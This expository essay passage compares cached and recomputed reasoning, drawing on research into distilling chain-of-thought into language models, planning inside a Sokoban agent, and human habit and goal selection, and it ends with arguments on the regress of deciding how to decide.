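Zhao and colleagues retrained a model on its own shortened chains of reasoning, which cut its reasoning on MATH problems by a third without lowering its accuracy. Other researchers have trained models to answer without writing any steps. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the results of a slower procedure without carrying it out.

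Distillation moves a network towards the optimal policy in Hanna and Corrado's theorem, which takes no thinking steps. Although this looks like the purest form of caching, the network may have learned to calculate its answers instead of storing them. It may run an algorithm within its layers, or a search that compares several possibilities before it produces an answer. Either might let it work out new cases without words, which a network with only stored answers can't do.

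### Expert iteration

Researchers were training networks on the results of slow searches well before reasoning models existed. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced a method called expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges with a chain of stones. The "expert" is a tree search, which judges moves by simulating thousands of games. The "apprentice" is a neural network that looks at a position and proposes a move without looking ahead. Training repeats four steps:

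1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches for good moves in each position.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to guide its next searches.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why the method needs both search and a network. Search finds strong moves from one position, but its results don't carry over to other positions, whereas a network can generalise. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, uses the same kind of loop. In amortized optimization terms, each round moves some of the computation from search into training.

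Anthony and colleagues first tested whether a network could match the search it imitated. They trained it on about 400,000 positions, and for most of them the search had simulated 10,000 games to choose a move. The trained network didn't look ahead, but it won 87 of 162 games against the search. It had learned from the share of simulations that each move received, which indicates how close the alternatives were. An earlier network trained only on the search's chosen moves predicted them about as well but played worse.

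The network then guided the search through a bonus added to each move's estimated value:

bonus = 100 · π(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the apprentice gives move a in position s, and n(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move. If the apprentice gives a move a probability of 0.5, the bonus starts at 50, far more than any estimate based on wins and losses. After 99 simulations of that move, it has shrunk to 0.5. The apprentice's learned probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, and the simulation results gradually become more important.

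The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, while doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%. As the loop continued, later apprentices easily beat experts from earlier in training.

In this system, caching and recomputation improve each other. The search also tries every available move at least once, so a low rating from the network can't rule a move out. In Chen, Li and Zou's theory, by contrast, a reasoning pattern that the model never used before training keeps a probability of zero. But the Hex search can correct the network because it simulates the game exactly. A language model has no such simulator for most questions, and has to judge its written steps with the same network that produced them.

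### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

A language model computes "horizontally" when it writes one token after another and "vertically" when each token passes through its layers. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to move reasoning from the horizontal direction to the vertical one, and called the result an implicit chain of thought.

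The method uses three networks. A teacher learns to write out the reasoning steps. A student learns to produce the answer from a selection of the teacher's internal activations, and an emulator learns to predict those activations from the question alone. The researchers then connect the emulator to the student and train the pair to give correct answers without the teacher. With this method, GPT-2 Medium multiplied five-digit numbers with 96% accuracy, compared with 2% when it learned from questions and answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it reached 22%.

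Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced this arrangement with stepwise internalization, which is simpler. They trained a single model to write out its reasoning steps. Then they deleted the beginning of the written reasoning from the training examples, continued training, and deleted more.

Long multiplication splits 12 × 34 into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model writes every number with its digits reversed, since that makes the steps easier to predict, so 48 becomes 8 4, 360 becomes 0 6 3, and the answer becomes 8 0 4.

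| Stage | Steps the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

By stage 3, the model has to account for the 48 without writing it, but it can still read the 360 from its own text. By stage 6, it has to compute the answer from the question entirely within its layers. In the experiments, the researchers removed eight tokens in each pass through the training data. Every removal makes the task abruptly harder, so about 2% of the time they removed a few extra tokens to prepare the model for the next stage.

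The table compares models that write their steps, models that never saw any steps, and models that lost their steps gradually.

| Task | Model | Writes steps | Never saw steps | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 × 9 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 99% |
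| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

The multiplication models can't have memorized the answers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, and the training set had 808,000 examples, roughly one in a trillion of those pairs. A model that gets 99% of new pairs right must be calculating. It also answers about 11 times as fast as the model that writes out its steps, which take around 246 tokens. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so the trained model must do much of this work in parallel.

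The finished model doesn't write out the steps, but it needed them in training, since the model that never saw them failed completely on the longer products. Written reasoning is therefore both a way for the model to learn how to solve the problem and a scratchpad to use while solving it, as Deng and colleagues point out.

But the method often fails. GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps for 11-digit numbers, though a partly trained version was more than 70% accurate at four times the usual speed. Removing 16 tokens per pass instead of eight prevented a model from learning seven-digit multiplication. Removing steps from the end worked much worse than removing them from the beginning, perhaps because the last steps depend on all the others and leave the model few positions to do the work in. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, but one solved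 the task and the other failed.

Results were weaker on the school problems. Mistral 7B kept about 43% of its gain from writing out steps, and Phi-3 kept about 7%. Phi-3 had been the best of the three models when it wrote its steps, so skill at written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model can do the same reasoning without writing it out.

### Training on the answers of slower methods

Stepwise internalization first trains the model on the intermediate steps, then removes them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, instead trained on final answers alone. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer each question several times by a slow method, then trained the same model to give the majority answer directly, so no person had to supply correct answers.

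One slow method has the model rephrase the question before answering it. On a simple puzzle, joining the last letters of some words so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb", the model was right 30.0% of the time when it answered directly and 44.5% when it rephrased first. After this method was distilled into it, the model answered directly with 98.0% accuracy.

Discarding questions without a majority answer explains part of this, since accuracy was 87.5% without the filter. Practice explains more, since the model reached 69.5% when the researchers trained it on its own filtered direct answers, without the slow method. The model could probably do the task already and mainly needed to learn how to interpret the question. If each puzzle used two words, as in the example, the experiment's 1,200 words were just enough for all 600 puzzles without repetition, so the model had probably learned a procedure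 rather than a list of answers.

A second puzzle gives better evidence that distillation transferred something from the slow method to the fast one. The model had to read a description of people flipping or not flipping a coin, then say which side was up. It scored 56.1% when answering directly, 77.2% when it rephrased the question first, and 75.7% when answering directly after distillation. Training the model on its own direct answers left it at 54.5%, so extra training alone had not helped.

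In another experiment, the slow method removed biased opinions from a prompt before answering a trivia question. Distillation raised accuracy on the biased prompts from 51.6% to 81.3%. The improvement seems to come from reading the prompt differently, which is more like a habit of attention than a stored fact.

The approach failed on complex mathematics that needs a chain of thought, and Deng and colleagues' multiplication results suggest why. Training on answers alone may be enough when a network can almost solve the problem in one pass, but longer calculations also require training on the steps.

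### Whether the network still takes the steps

A correct answer without written steps doesn't show how the network found it. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) looked for the unwritten steps in the activations of two models. The first was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model prompted to answer directly. The second was a version of Mistral 7B trained to skip written steps through stepwise internalization on GSM8K.

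In a typical problem, E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5 and A = B − 1, and the task is to find A. The values from E to A are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. For each layer, Yu trained a simple classifier to read each of these values from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Every value lay between 0 and 19, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

In Mistral, the classifier could read the values in order, each a few layers after the one before it. The second value began to appear clearly at about layer 20 in three-step problems and at about layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the network ran out of layers before it reached the last two values, and its accuracy fell to 4.8%, no better than guessing. The network is running a compiled algorithm, and its depth limits how many steps it can complete.

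In Qwen, the classifiers detected the starting value and the final answer, but hardly any of the intermediate values when a problem had more than one. Yu suspects that the model guessed the answer from experience instead of working through the steps. He also rewrote the problems in two ways, reversing the order of the equations and dividing every number by ten. Neither change makes much difference to a model that writes out its steps.

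| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (trained to skip steps) | 3 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral | 4 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| Mistral | 5 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen (told to skip steps) | 3 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen | 4 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen | 5 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

Qwen's 65.2% on five-step problems is hard to explain as guessing from experience, since the numbers were random. It may instead have calculated while reading. A language model processes the prompt from left to right, so it could work out D at the end of the second equation, C at the end of the third, and so on. By the last token it would have only one subtraction left, and a classifier applied only to that token would miss the earlier values. Reversing the equations prevents this, because no value is available until E = 8, which now comes last.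 Qwen's fall to 14.9% on the reversed problems fits this explanation, and its small loss on the rescaled ones suggests that it had not simply memorised a format.

Mistral's results are more damaging to implicit reasoning. It evidently calculated the intermediate values, yet dividing every number by ten cut its accuracy on three-step problems from 78.2% to 10.0%. Qwen models that wrote out their steps, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored nearly 100% on every version. Compiling the steps seems to have tied Mistral to the kind of problem it had practised. By that measure, its silent reasoning is more like a habit than written reasoning is, because it depends on a familiar cue and fails when a harmless detail changes. (The comparison is between different models, so some of the gap may come from Qwen's better general training.)

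### Why some steps are hard to skip

In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why some reasoning is hard to compress. They study the parity problem, in which every input is 1 or −1 and the answer is the product of a few of the inputs, but the model isn't told which ones. Suppose the answer is the product of four inputs. Knowing three of them gives no information about the answer, because the fourth can reverse it. Li and colleagues call this an interaction of order 4, because the answer depends on four inputs jointly and on no smaller group of them.

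Written steps reduce the order. The model can multiply one pair, multiply the other pair, and then multiply the two results, so that each step combines only two values. If it skips the intermediate results, it has to discover the dependence on all four inputs at once. For an interaction of order r in a text of m tokens, the theory gives:

strength of the learning signal ∝ m^(−r)

number of training examples needed ∝ m^(2(r − 1)), apart from a logarithmic factor

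With m = 16, going from order 2 to order 4 makes the signal 256 times weaker and multiplies the number of examples needed by 65,536. The proof covers only a simplified network with a single attention layer, and parity is an extreme case because knowing only some of the inputs is useless. In most real problems, partial knowledge helps. Still, the theory helps explain why GPT-2 Small learned nothing about nine-digit multiplication from answers alone. Removing the written reasoning gradually may have succeeded because the model had to learn only a small change at each stage.

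Li and colleagues also argue that many everyday questions don't need the skipped steps. A model asked which continent the Louvre is on can go straight from "Louvre" to "Europe" because the two are associated in its training text. They estimated how often groups of words in a question predict its answer better than any smaller group. In commonsense questions, most of the useful information came from small groups, but in mathematical questions larger groups also mattered. A model can therefore do well on a commonsense test without written steps by using stored associations, even if it has compiled no reasoning.

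To exclude such shortcuts, the researchers wrote logic puzzles about randomly named characters, with 3 to 10 steps of AND, OR, XOR and NOT. They then trained small Qwen3 models to replace the written steps with a few wordless "latent" tokens. Qwen3-4B averaged 77.9% with an ordinary version of this training. Their method, ALiCoT, also trains each latent token to resemble the model's representation of the step it replaces, which raised the average to 95.0%. The model scored 100% when it wrote its steps. Qwen3-0.6B scored 71.4% with the ordinary method and 83.9% with ALiCoT, which produced answers about 54 times as fast as written reasoning.

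These results show that small models can compress ten steps of strict logic with modest losses if training keeps the computation without words close to the written reasoning. The logic has only two truth values, so guessing would probably score about 50%, which makes the 71.4% less impressive than it looks. The training and test puzzles also covered the same range of lengths, so the results don't show whether the models could handle more than ten steps. The largest models have many more layers, so they might compress longer chains.

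### Planning inside a model-free network

An algorithm for multiplication follows fixed steps, but some problems require an agent to consider a plan, reject it and try another. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such a search in a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network learned by model-free reinforcement over 250 million moves, with no built-in search program. Before each move, it passes its internal state through the same layers three times.

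Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers on the network's activations. For each square of the board, one classifier predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than classifiers given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

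The network built the routes gradually, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some examples it laid out a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, its plans became more accurate. The extra time also helped it solve more levels, and this benefit emerged during training at about the same time as the plans.

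An agent with fixed reflexes might also have predictable future moves, so the researchers tested whether the plans controlled the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activations to represent the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never enter and to point the agent towards the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. A similar intervention on a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

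This is strong evidence that model-free reward can produce a network that plans. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on selected examples. The network's design also helps, since its internal grid matches the board square by square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Model-free training doesn't guarantee planning, since the language models that Wang, Gui and colleagues trained on Sokoban drifted into reasoning that hardly depended on the puzzle.

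### Telling answers, algorithms and searches apart

These experiments suggest several ways to find out what a network has stored. The table gives the result to expect in each case.

| Test | Stored answers | Compiled algorithm | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problem of a familiar kind | Fails | Succeeds | Usually succeeds |
| More steps than in training | Fails | Fails once the layers run out | May succeed with more time |
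| Changed premise | Gives the old answer | Succeeds if the premise is one of its inputs | Changes the plan |
| Extra computing time | No benefit | Little benefit once it has finished | Improves the plan |
| Reading the activations | No intermediate results | Intermediate results in order | Several candidate plans |

No single test is decisive. A network may fail on a longer problem because the numbers fall outside the range it can represent, and a classifier may miss intermediate results that the network stores in another place or form. The boundary between the last two columns is also not sharp, because a search is an algorithm. It differs from other algorithms in that the network evaluates alternatives and drops those that won't work.

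Changing the premises, the counterpart of outcome devaluation, is the most useful test of the claim about habits. Bush and colleagues gave their agent levels in which walls appeared or disappeared during play, and others with more boxes than it had seen in training. In their examples, the agent revised its plans to suit the new situation without further reward, whereas an agent that had stored only a route would keep heading for the new wall.

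The distilled language models have passed fewer of these tests. GPT-2 Small can multiply new pairs of numbers, so it can't be recalling stored answers, but Deng and colleagues trained and tested each multiplication model on numbers of a single length. Mistral performs its steps in order but fails when the problem is longer or the numbers are ten times smaller, as a narrow algorithm would.

Giving a language model more time is harder than making a Sokoban agent stand still, because the model normally gains time by writing more words. Deng and colleagues cite work by Pfau and colleagues in which language models used meaningless filler tokens in place of written reasoning. Such filler could serve the same purpose as standing still. If a distilled model solved longer problems when it had filler to write, or switched from one candidate answer to another while writing it, that would be evidence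 that the model was searching and not just running a compiled sequence of steps.

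## Habits within human planning

Expert iteration turns the results of a slow search into quick responses, and something similar happens in people. Kool, Cushman and Gershman's *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto with a three-state decision problem. Participants learned that action A paid more than action B in state 1, and later that state 3 paid more than state 2, but A led to state 2. When they returned to state 1, the experimenters told them that only the first action would now count towards their pay. Participants still shifted towards B.

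A planner would have followed the instruction and stayed with A, while a purely model-free learner would have had no new experience of B to learn from. Participants probably replayed the problem in their minds between stages, which updated their stored values. A short rest before the last stage increased the shift. A distracting task reduced the shift when given during the third stage but not during the last, so by then participants were apparently using the stored values.

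Habit can also influence planning. In other experiments, stored values affected which goals people pursued, which options they considered and how far ahead they looked.

### Goals selected by past reward

Kool and colleagues explain that it may be efficient to select a goal by its past value and then plan how to reach it, because nobody has time to evaluate every possible goal. They give the example of a journalist, who has much the same goals every day, such as finding out what has happened, getting interviews and writing a draft. But interviewing a president takes different steps from interviewing a dissident.

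Cushman and Morris tested this idea in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015). Participants saw two of four possible actions on each trial. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state and actions 2 and 4 to a red one, where participants could win a reward. Choosing action 1 therefore showed that the participant was aiming for blue. Every action also had the same small chance of leading to a green state.

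The critical trials were those in which a participant chose action 1, landed on green by chance and won a reward there. Suppose the next trial offers actions 3 and 4. The three ways of choosing predict different effects:

| Way of choosing | What the reward on green changes | Effect on the choice between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary habit | The stored value of action 1 | None |
| Planning alone | The estimated value of green | None, as 3 and 4 lead there equally often |
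| Habitual goal, then planning | The stored value of aiming for blue | Action 3 becomes more likely |

Kool and colleagues report that participants showed the third pattern across several experiments. The reward on green made them more likely to aim for blue again, even by a different action, although it gave them no reason to do so. They must also have used their knowledge that action 3 led to blue, since the reward had followed a different action.

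This task involved only one step of planning. A participant who thought of 1 and 3 as "the blue actions" might have transferred a preference from one to the other without much planning. Even so, the reward had strengthened something more general than a single response.

In a later study, *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) had 86 people judge moving shapes by colour, shape or direction. Correct answers under one of these rules earned a reward 85% of the time, compared with 15% under the others. After the rewards stopped, participants were still more accurate and 1.7% faster with the rule that had been rewarded more often. The researchers found no reliable evidence that this advantage made the other rules harder to use. A symbol on the screen told participants which rule to apply, so the study tested how well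 they carried out a given goal more than how they selected one.

### Options that come to mind

Before people can compare options, they have to think of some. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that a few options come to mind according to their cached value, and that people then evaluate those options for the present situation.

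In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, contained seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards, they listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had immediately rejected, and rated how much they liked each food in general and how well it suited the situation.

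The 185 participants in the analysis mostly thought of foods they liked. They rated 66% of the foods above the midpoint for general liking, but only 49% above it for suitability. A third of the foods fell below the midpoint for suitability, compared with 13% for liking. When the researchers considered both ratings together, general liking was the stronger predictor of whether a food came to mind. Suitability still had some effect, perhaps because people also searched their memory for foods with features such as "dry".

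The lists depended on memory, and people probably cook foods more often when they like them, so familiarity could explain part of the result. In *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016) also used tasks in which participants learned new associations, which helps to separate value from everyday familiarity. Options with a high past value kept coming to mind even when the task explicitly ruled them out.

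Simulations illustrate why this arrangement is usually useful. Morris and colleagues gave an agent 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out an action's present value took one unit, performing an action took 25, and looking up cached values took none. An agent that evaluated every action had time to perform the best one once, while an agent that relied only on cached values could act 41 times but often chose badly. When past and present values were imperfectly correlated, the most successful agents considered between 2 and 12 actions before each choice.

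A person who evaluates options carefully can therefore still miss the best one because it never came to mind.

### Planning until habit

Stored values can also stand in for the part of the future that a person does not work out. On this account, people look ahead a few steps, add up the rewards they expect, and use a cached value for everything after that. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, write the value of a path after two steps of planning as:

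V = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · V_stored(s′)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the first two steps, γ is the discount factor, and V_stored(s′) is the cached value of the state s′ that the path reaches.

Suppose someone is choosing between two walks with three stops each, and γ is 0.9. The western walk passes a market worth 1 and a garden worth 1, and ends at a café with a stored value of 8. The eastern walk passes a bridge worth 2 and a museum worth 2, and ends at a bakery with a stored value of 4. The café closed last week, and the person has read about it.

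| Walk | Looking two steps ahead | Looking three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| West | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 8 = 8.38 | 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.90 |
| East | 2 + 1.8 + 0.81 × 4 = 7.04 | 2 + 1.8 + 3.24 = 7.04 |

A person who looks two steps ahead goes west, because the cached value still reflects an open café. Planning one more step would account for the closure and reverse the choice. The error comes from the outdated cached value, even though the person planned the first two steps.

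Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, looked for this kind of planning in a game with two choices per trial. Each choice led to one place 70% of the time (a common transition) and to another 30% of the time (a rare one). One of four final places held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials before moving. After a win, the three strategies give different advice about whether to repeat the first choice:

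| Transitions on the winning trial | Habit only | One step, then habit | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare, common | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A person who plans fully aims for the place where the reward was. Someone who plans only one step ahead aims for the intermediate place they visited on the way, because its stored value has just risen. Someone acting only on habit repeats whatever they did before the reward.

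Fifteen people had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. A mixture of full planning and planning until habit, without a purely habitual strategy, best described the first choice in both groups. The hurried group relied more on planning until habit. The size of this difference is uncertain because the groups were small, and in one comparison, after trials without a reward, the groups did not differ in their use of planning until habit.

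These results also suggest that habit and planning combine in ways other than habitual goal selection. Keramati and colleagues note that a person who simply returned to previously rewarded goals would behave in this game much like someone acting from habit alone, and their participants did not behave that way.

Looking further ahead reduces the influence of the cache. If stored values have a variance of σ², Sezener and colleagues calculate that the uncertainty they contribute is γ⁴σ² after two steps and γ⁶σ² after three. With γ at 0.9, it falls from 0.66σ² to 0.53σ². Their algorithm looks one step further along a path only if the expected gain outweighs the time it takes, and there is a gain only if the new information could change the choice. By this standard, recalculating the octagon's side to more decimal places was pointless.

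In simulations, the algorithm reproduced several known patterns, including shallower planning under time pressure. In a grid with the goal in one corner, it searched in all directions before it had any experience and mainly towards the goal afterwards. Stored values can therefore influence the direction of a search as well as where it stops. The simulations don't show that people follow the same rule.

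### Learning how to plan

People may also learn from reward which kinds of thinking are worthwhile, a process psychologists call metacognitive reinforcement learning. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) cite work by Krueger, Lieder and Griffiths suggesting that people learn from experience a metalevel policy, which is a rule for deciding which computations to run and when to stop. Such a rule predicts the value of a mental operation from features of the task and the person's current beliefs. In at least some cases, the learning seems to be model-free.

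Callaway and colleagues then built an algorithm that learns such a rule. In one test, it had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, and each round of deliberation added a piece of evidence but carried a penalty. The learned rule combined estimates of how much the prediction would improve with one more round and with complete information. It came within 5.2% of the best possible performance at every penalty they tried, and on average did 20% better than a rule that treated each round as the last. A stored rule for when to stop can therefore work very well, at least on the kind of problem it was learned from. Because the test was of a machine, it shows only that such learning could serve people well.

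An experiment described by Kool and colleagues gives more direct evidence that people plan more when planning earns them more. The experiment multiplied the rewards by five on some trials. Participants planned more on those trials in a task where planning increased their winnings, but not in a similar task where it made no difference, so the larger rewards alone evidently did not cause the extra planning. Kool and colleagues suggest that the brain learns a value for each way of choosing, based on the rewards it has brought and the effort it took. If so, the decision to plan also depends partly on cached values.

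A learned method can also persist when an easier one would work. In experiments that Luchins published in 1942, people had to measure out water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest jar and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, they had to get 20 with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. Many people kept using the longer method, while people without the practice usually found the shorter one.

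The mistake only made Luchins's participants do more work than necessary, since both methods give the right answer. In this respect, it is more like a reasoning model's redundant check than the model's errors on altered problems, where the familiar method gives a wrong answer.

### Whether habits store values

Many of these experiments treat a habit as a stored value, but this definition is controversial. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe habits as responses that a familiar setting triggers directly. Their example is a professor who heads for his usual door even though he knows it is closed for renovation, then changes course when he notices his mistake.

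In a value-free theory, habits depend on how often a person has done something in a given setting, not on how well it turned out. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes two laws that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago. His law of effect holds that people repeat actions that brought rewards, and his law of exercise holds that they tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward.

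Recent experiments support a role for repetition in forming habits. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied the frequency of a response independently of its value. Responses chosen more often during training became stronger habits at test, and these habits had little connection with value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) concludes from its modelling that people learned habitual sequences through repetition alone.

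In everyday life, it is hard to tell whether reward or repetition creates habits, because people repeat what they enjoy. In the questionnaires of *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* (2023), people rated their more habitual behaviours as more rewarding. Reward could create habits directly, or it could just lead people to repeat an action until the repetition makes it habitual.

Repetition alone can't explain Cushman and Morris's result, because a participant makes the same choice whether or not a reward follows. But a supporter of the value-free theory could accept the result and deny that it concerns habits. They would treat the cached value in planning until habit as an ordinary estimate, like a chess player's count of the remaining pieces. The people in these experiments would still be planning with stored judgements that could be out of date.

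Laboratory experiments may also not produce real habits in people. Nebe and colleagues call habits "extremely hard to elicit in the lab", and the failed attempts to reproduce Tricomi's snack experiment support this. Cushman and Morris measured how a recent reward affected later choices, which is very different from measuring a routine that someone has followed for years.

Researchers also disagree about whether habit directs planning or planning directs habit. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that a planner selects ready-made sequences of actions, which then run as units. Both arrangements may exist. Morris (2022), in *Habits of thought*, found that people kept choosing goals and options that had been rewarded, even when they knew the reward was irrelevant. But they used only planning to choose among sequences of button presses they had learned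 as units.

### How far the likeness to language models goes

Like the journalist, a reasoning model could set a familiar subgoal out of habit and then plan a way to pursue it that fits the problem. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid models, in which the reasoning model chose the operations and the base model carried them out, are consistent with this. A model could therefore check its work out of habit without doing the calculations by rote.

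The dispute about what habits store also has a counterpart in training. GRPO directly changes how likely the model is to write each word without keeping a table of values, so the result resembles a value-free habit, although reward produces it. Learning to predict text or to imitate R1 is closer to the law of exercise, because the model becomes more likely to write what it has often seen, whether or not that text led to a right answer.

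Habits in people and reasoning models are less alike in their effect on effort. In people, stored values mostly shorten deliberation by limiting the options and replacing the last steps of a plan, whereas the suspected habit in reasoning models is often to keep deliberating. In the experiment with larger prizes, people planned more only where planning earned them more, but R1 and QwQ produced a greater number of complete solutions on easier problems. Effort pushes people to deliberate less, and a model trained without a discount or a length penalty has little such pressure.

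Limits on deliberation can have opposite effects in people and language models. Hurried people relied more on stored values, but Qwen3-32B solved more of Jang and colleagues' altered competition problems when it was allowed less reasoning.

Morris and colleagues could distinguish the foods people thought of from those they chose. Researchers could usefully run a similar test on language models by ruling out the usual method in a problem, then recording how often the chain of thought mentions that method and how often the model goes on to use it. A model that mentions the method and rejects it would resemble a person who thinks of steak after dental surgery but chooses something softer. The model that got the rabbit puzzle wrong had considered the plain reading first, so it failed at the later stage of choosing.

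## Whether recomputing only moves the cache up a level

If Kool and colleagues are right that people learn a value for each way of choosing, then even the decision to plan depends partly on past reward. The strong version of the claim about language models extends this to every decision a model could make about its own reasoning:

1. A policy shaped by past reward produces the model's reasoning.
2. If the model decides to reason differently, the same policy produces that decision.
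3. The same is true of any decision about how to make that decision, and so on upwards.
4. Something stored therefore always decides.
5. A model that works a question out afresh therefore relies on its cache as much as a model that recalls the answer.

"Past reward" is too narrow, since much of what reasoning models do comes from predicting text and imitating other models. Changing it to "past training" corrects the premise without affecting the other steps. The argument is then sound as far as step 4, but it applies to far more than language models. A person's ways of thinking come from inheritance, schooling and experience, and a chess program searches by rules that its programmers wrote. No agent can choose how to think without already having some way of choosing, so step 4 doesn't distinguish rigid reasoners from flexible ones.

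Step 5 doesn't follow, because a policy can stay fixed and still produce new answers in new situations, as the pupil's long division does. How far an agent relies on its cache depends on which present facts can change what it does, and step 4 contains nothing about that.

### Deciding how to decide

Step 3 also raises the older worry that an agent might never be able to begin if every decision needs an earlier decision about how to make it. The statistician Leonard Savage described a related problem in 1967. To follow expected utility theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for this cost or whether that would "entail paradox."

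The economist Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes an agent that can take either $100 or a payment that is nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it hasn't worked out whether the number is prime.

If the agent thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the uncertain payment is worth $100 on average, the same as the certain one. But if the agent can test the number for $10, it can take whichever payment is larger, which is worth 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 − 10 = $140. Testing is therefore a third option, and the best so far. The agent may not know how long the test will take, or whether its calculator can manage it, so it might buy a book of algorithms first, though it may not know whether the book is worth buying either.

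Lipman asks whether a list of options can ever be complete. Let U(O) be the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U) be all its options once it can also try to resolve that uncertainty. A complete list is a fixed point:

O = D(U(O))

At a fixed point, the list already contains every way of thinking further about the list. Adding one level after another generally doesn't reach one, even after infinitely many levels, because a procedure could use one computation from every level in turn and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore adds more levels after those infinitely many. He proves that a long enough sequence reaches a fixed point if no single computation draws on too many parts of the agent's uncertainty at once. The agent then takes the option it perceives as best.

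Only the theorist works through this hierarchy, so the agent doesn't need to think infinitely many thoughts. But the proof doesn't show how to construct the complete list, and it takes as given the agent's perceptions, which Lipman calls "gut-level" and accepts may be badly mistaken. He also notes that no procedure in the model can resolve the uncertainty about that procedure itself. His result removes the appearance of paradox but doesn't refute step 4, because the agent's final choice still rests on an unexamined judgement.

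In everyday life, people stop moving to higher levels of deliberation after a few steps. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Hanti Lin (2014) argues that an agent can rationally stop once further deliberation no longer obviously beats one of the acts already available. The agent doesn't have to prove that stopping is best.

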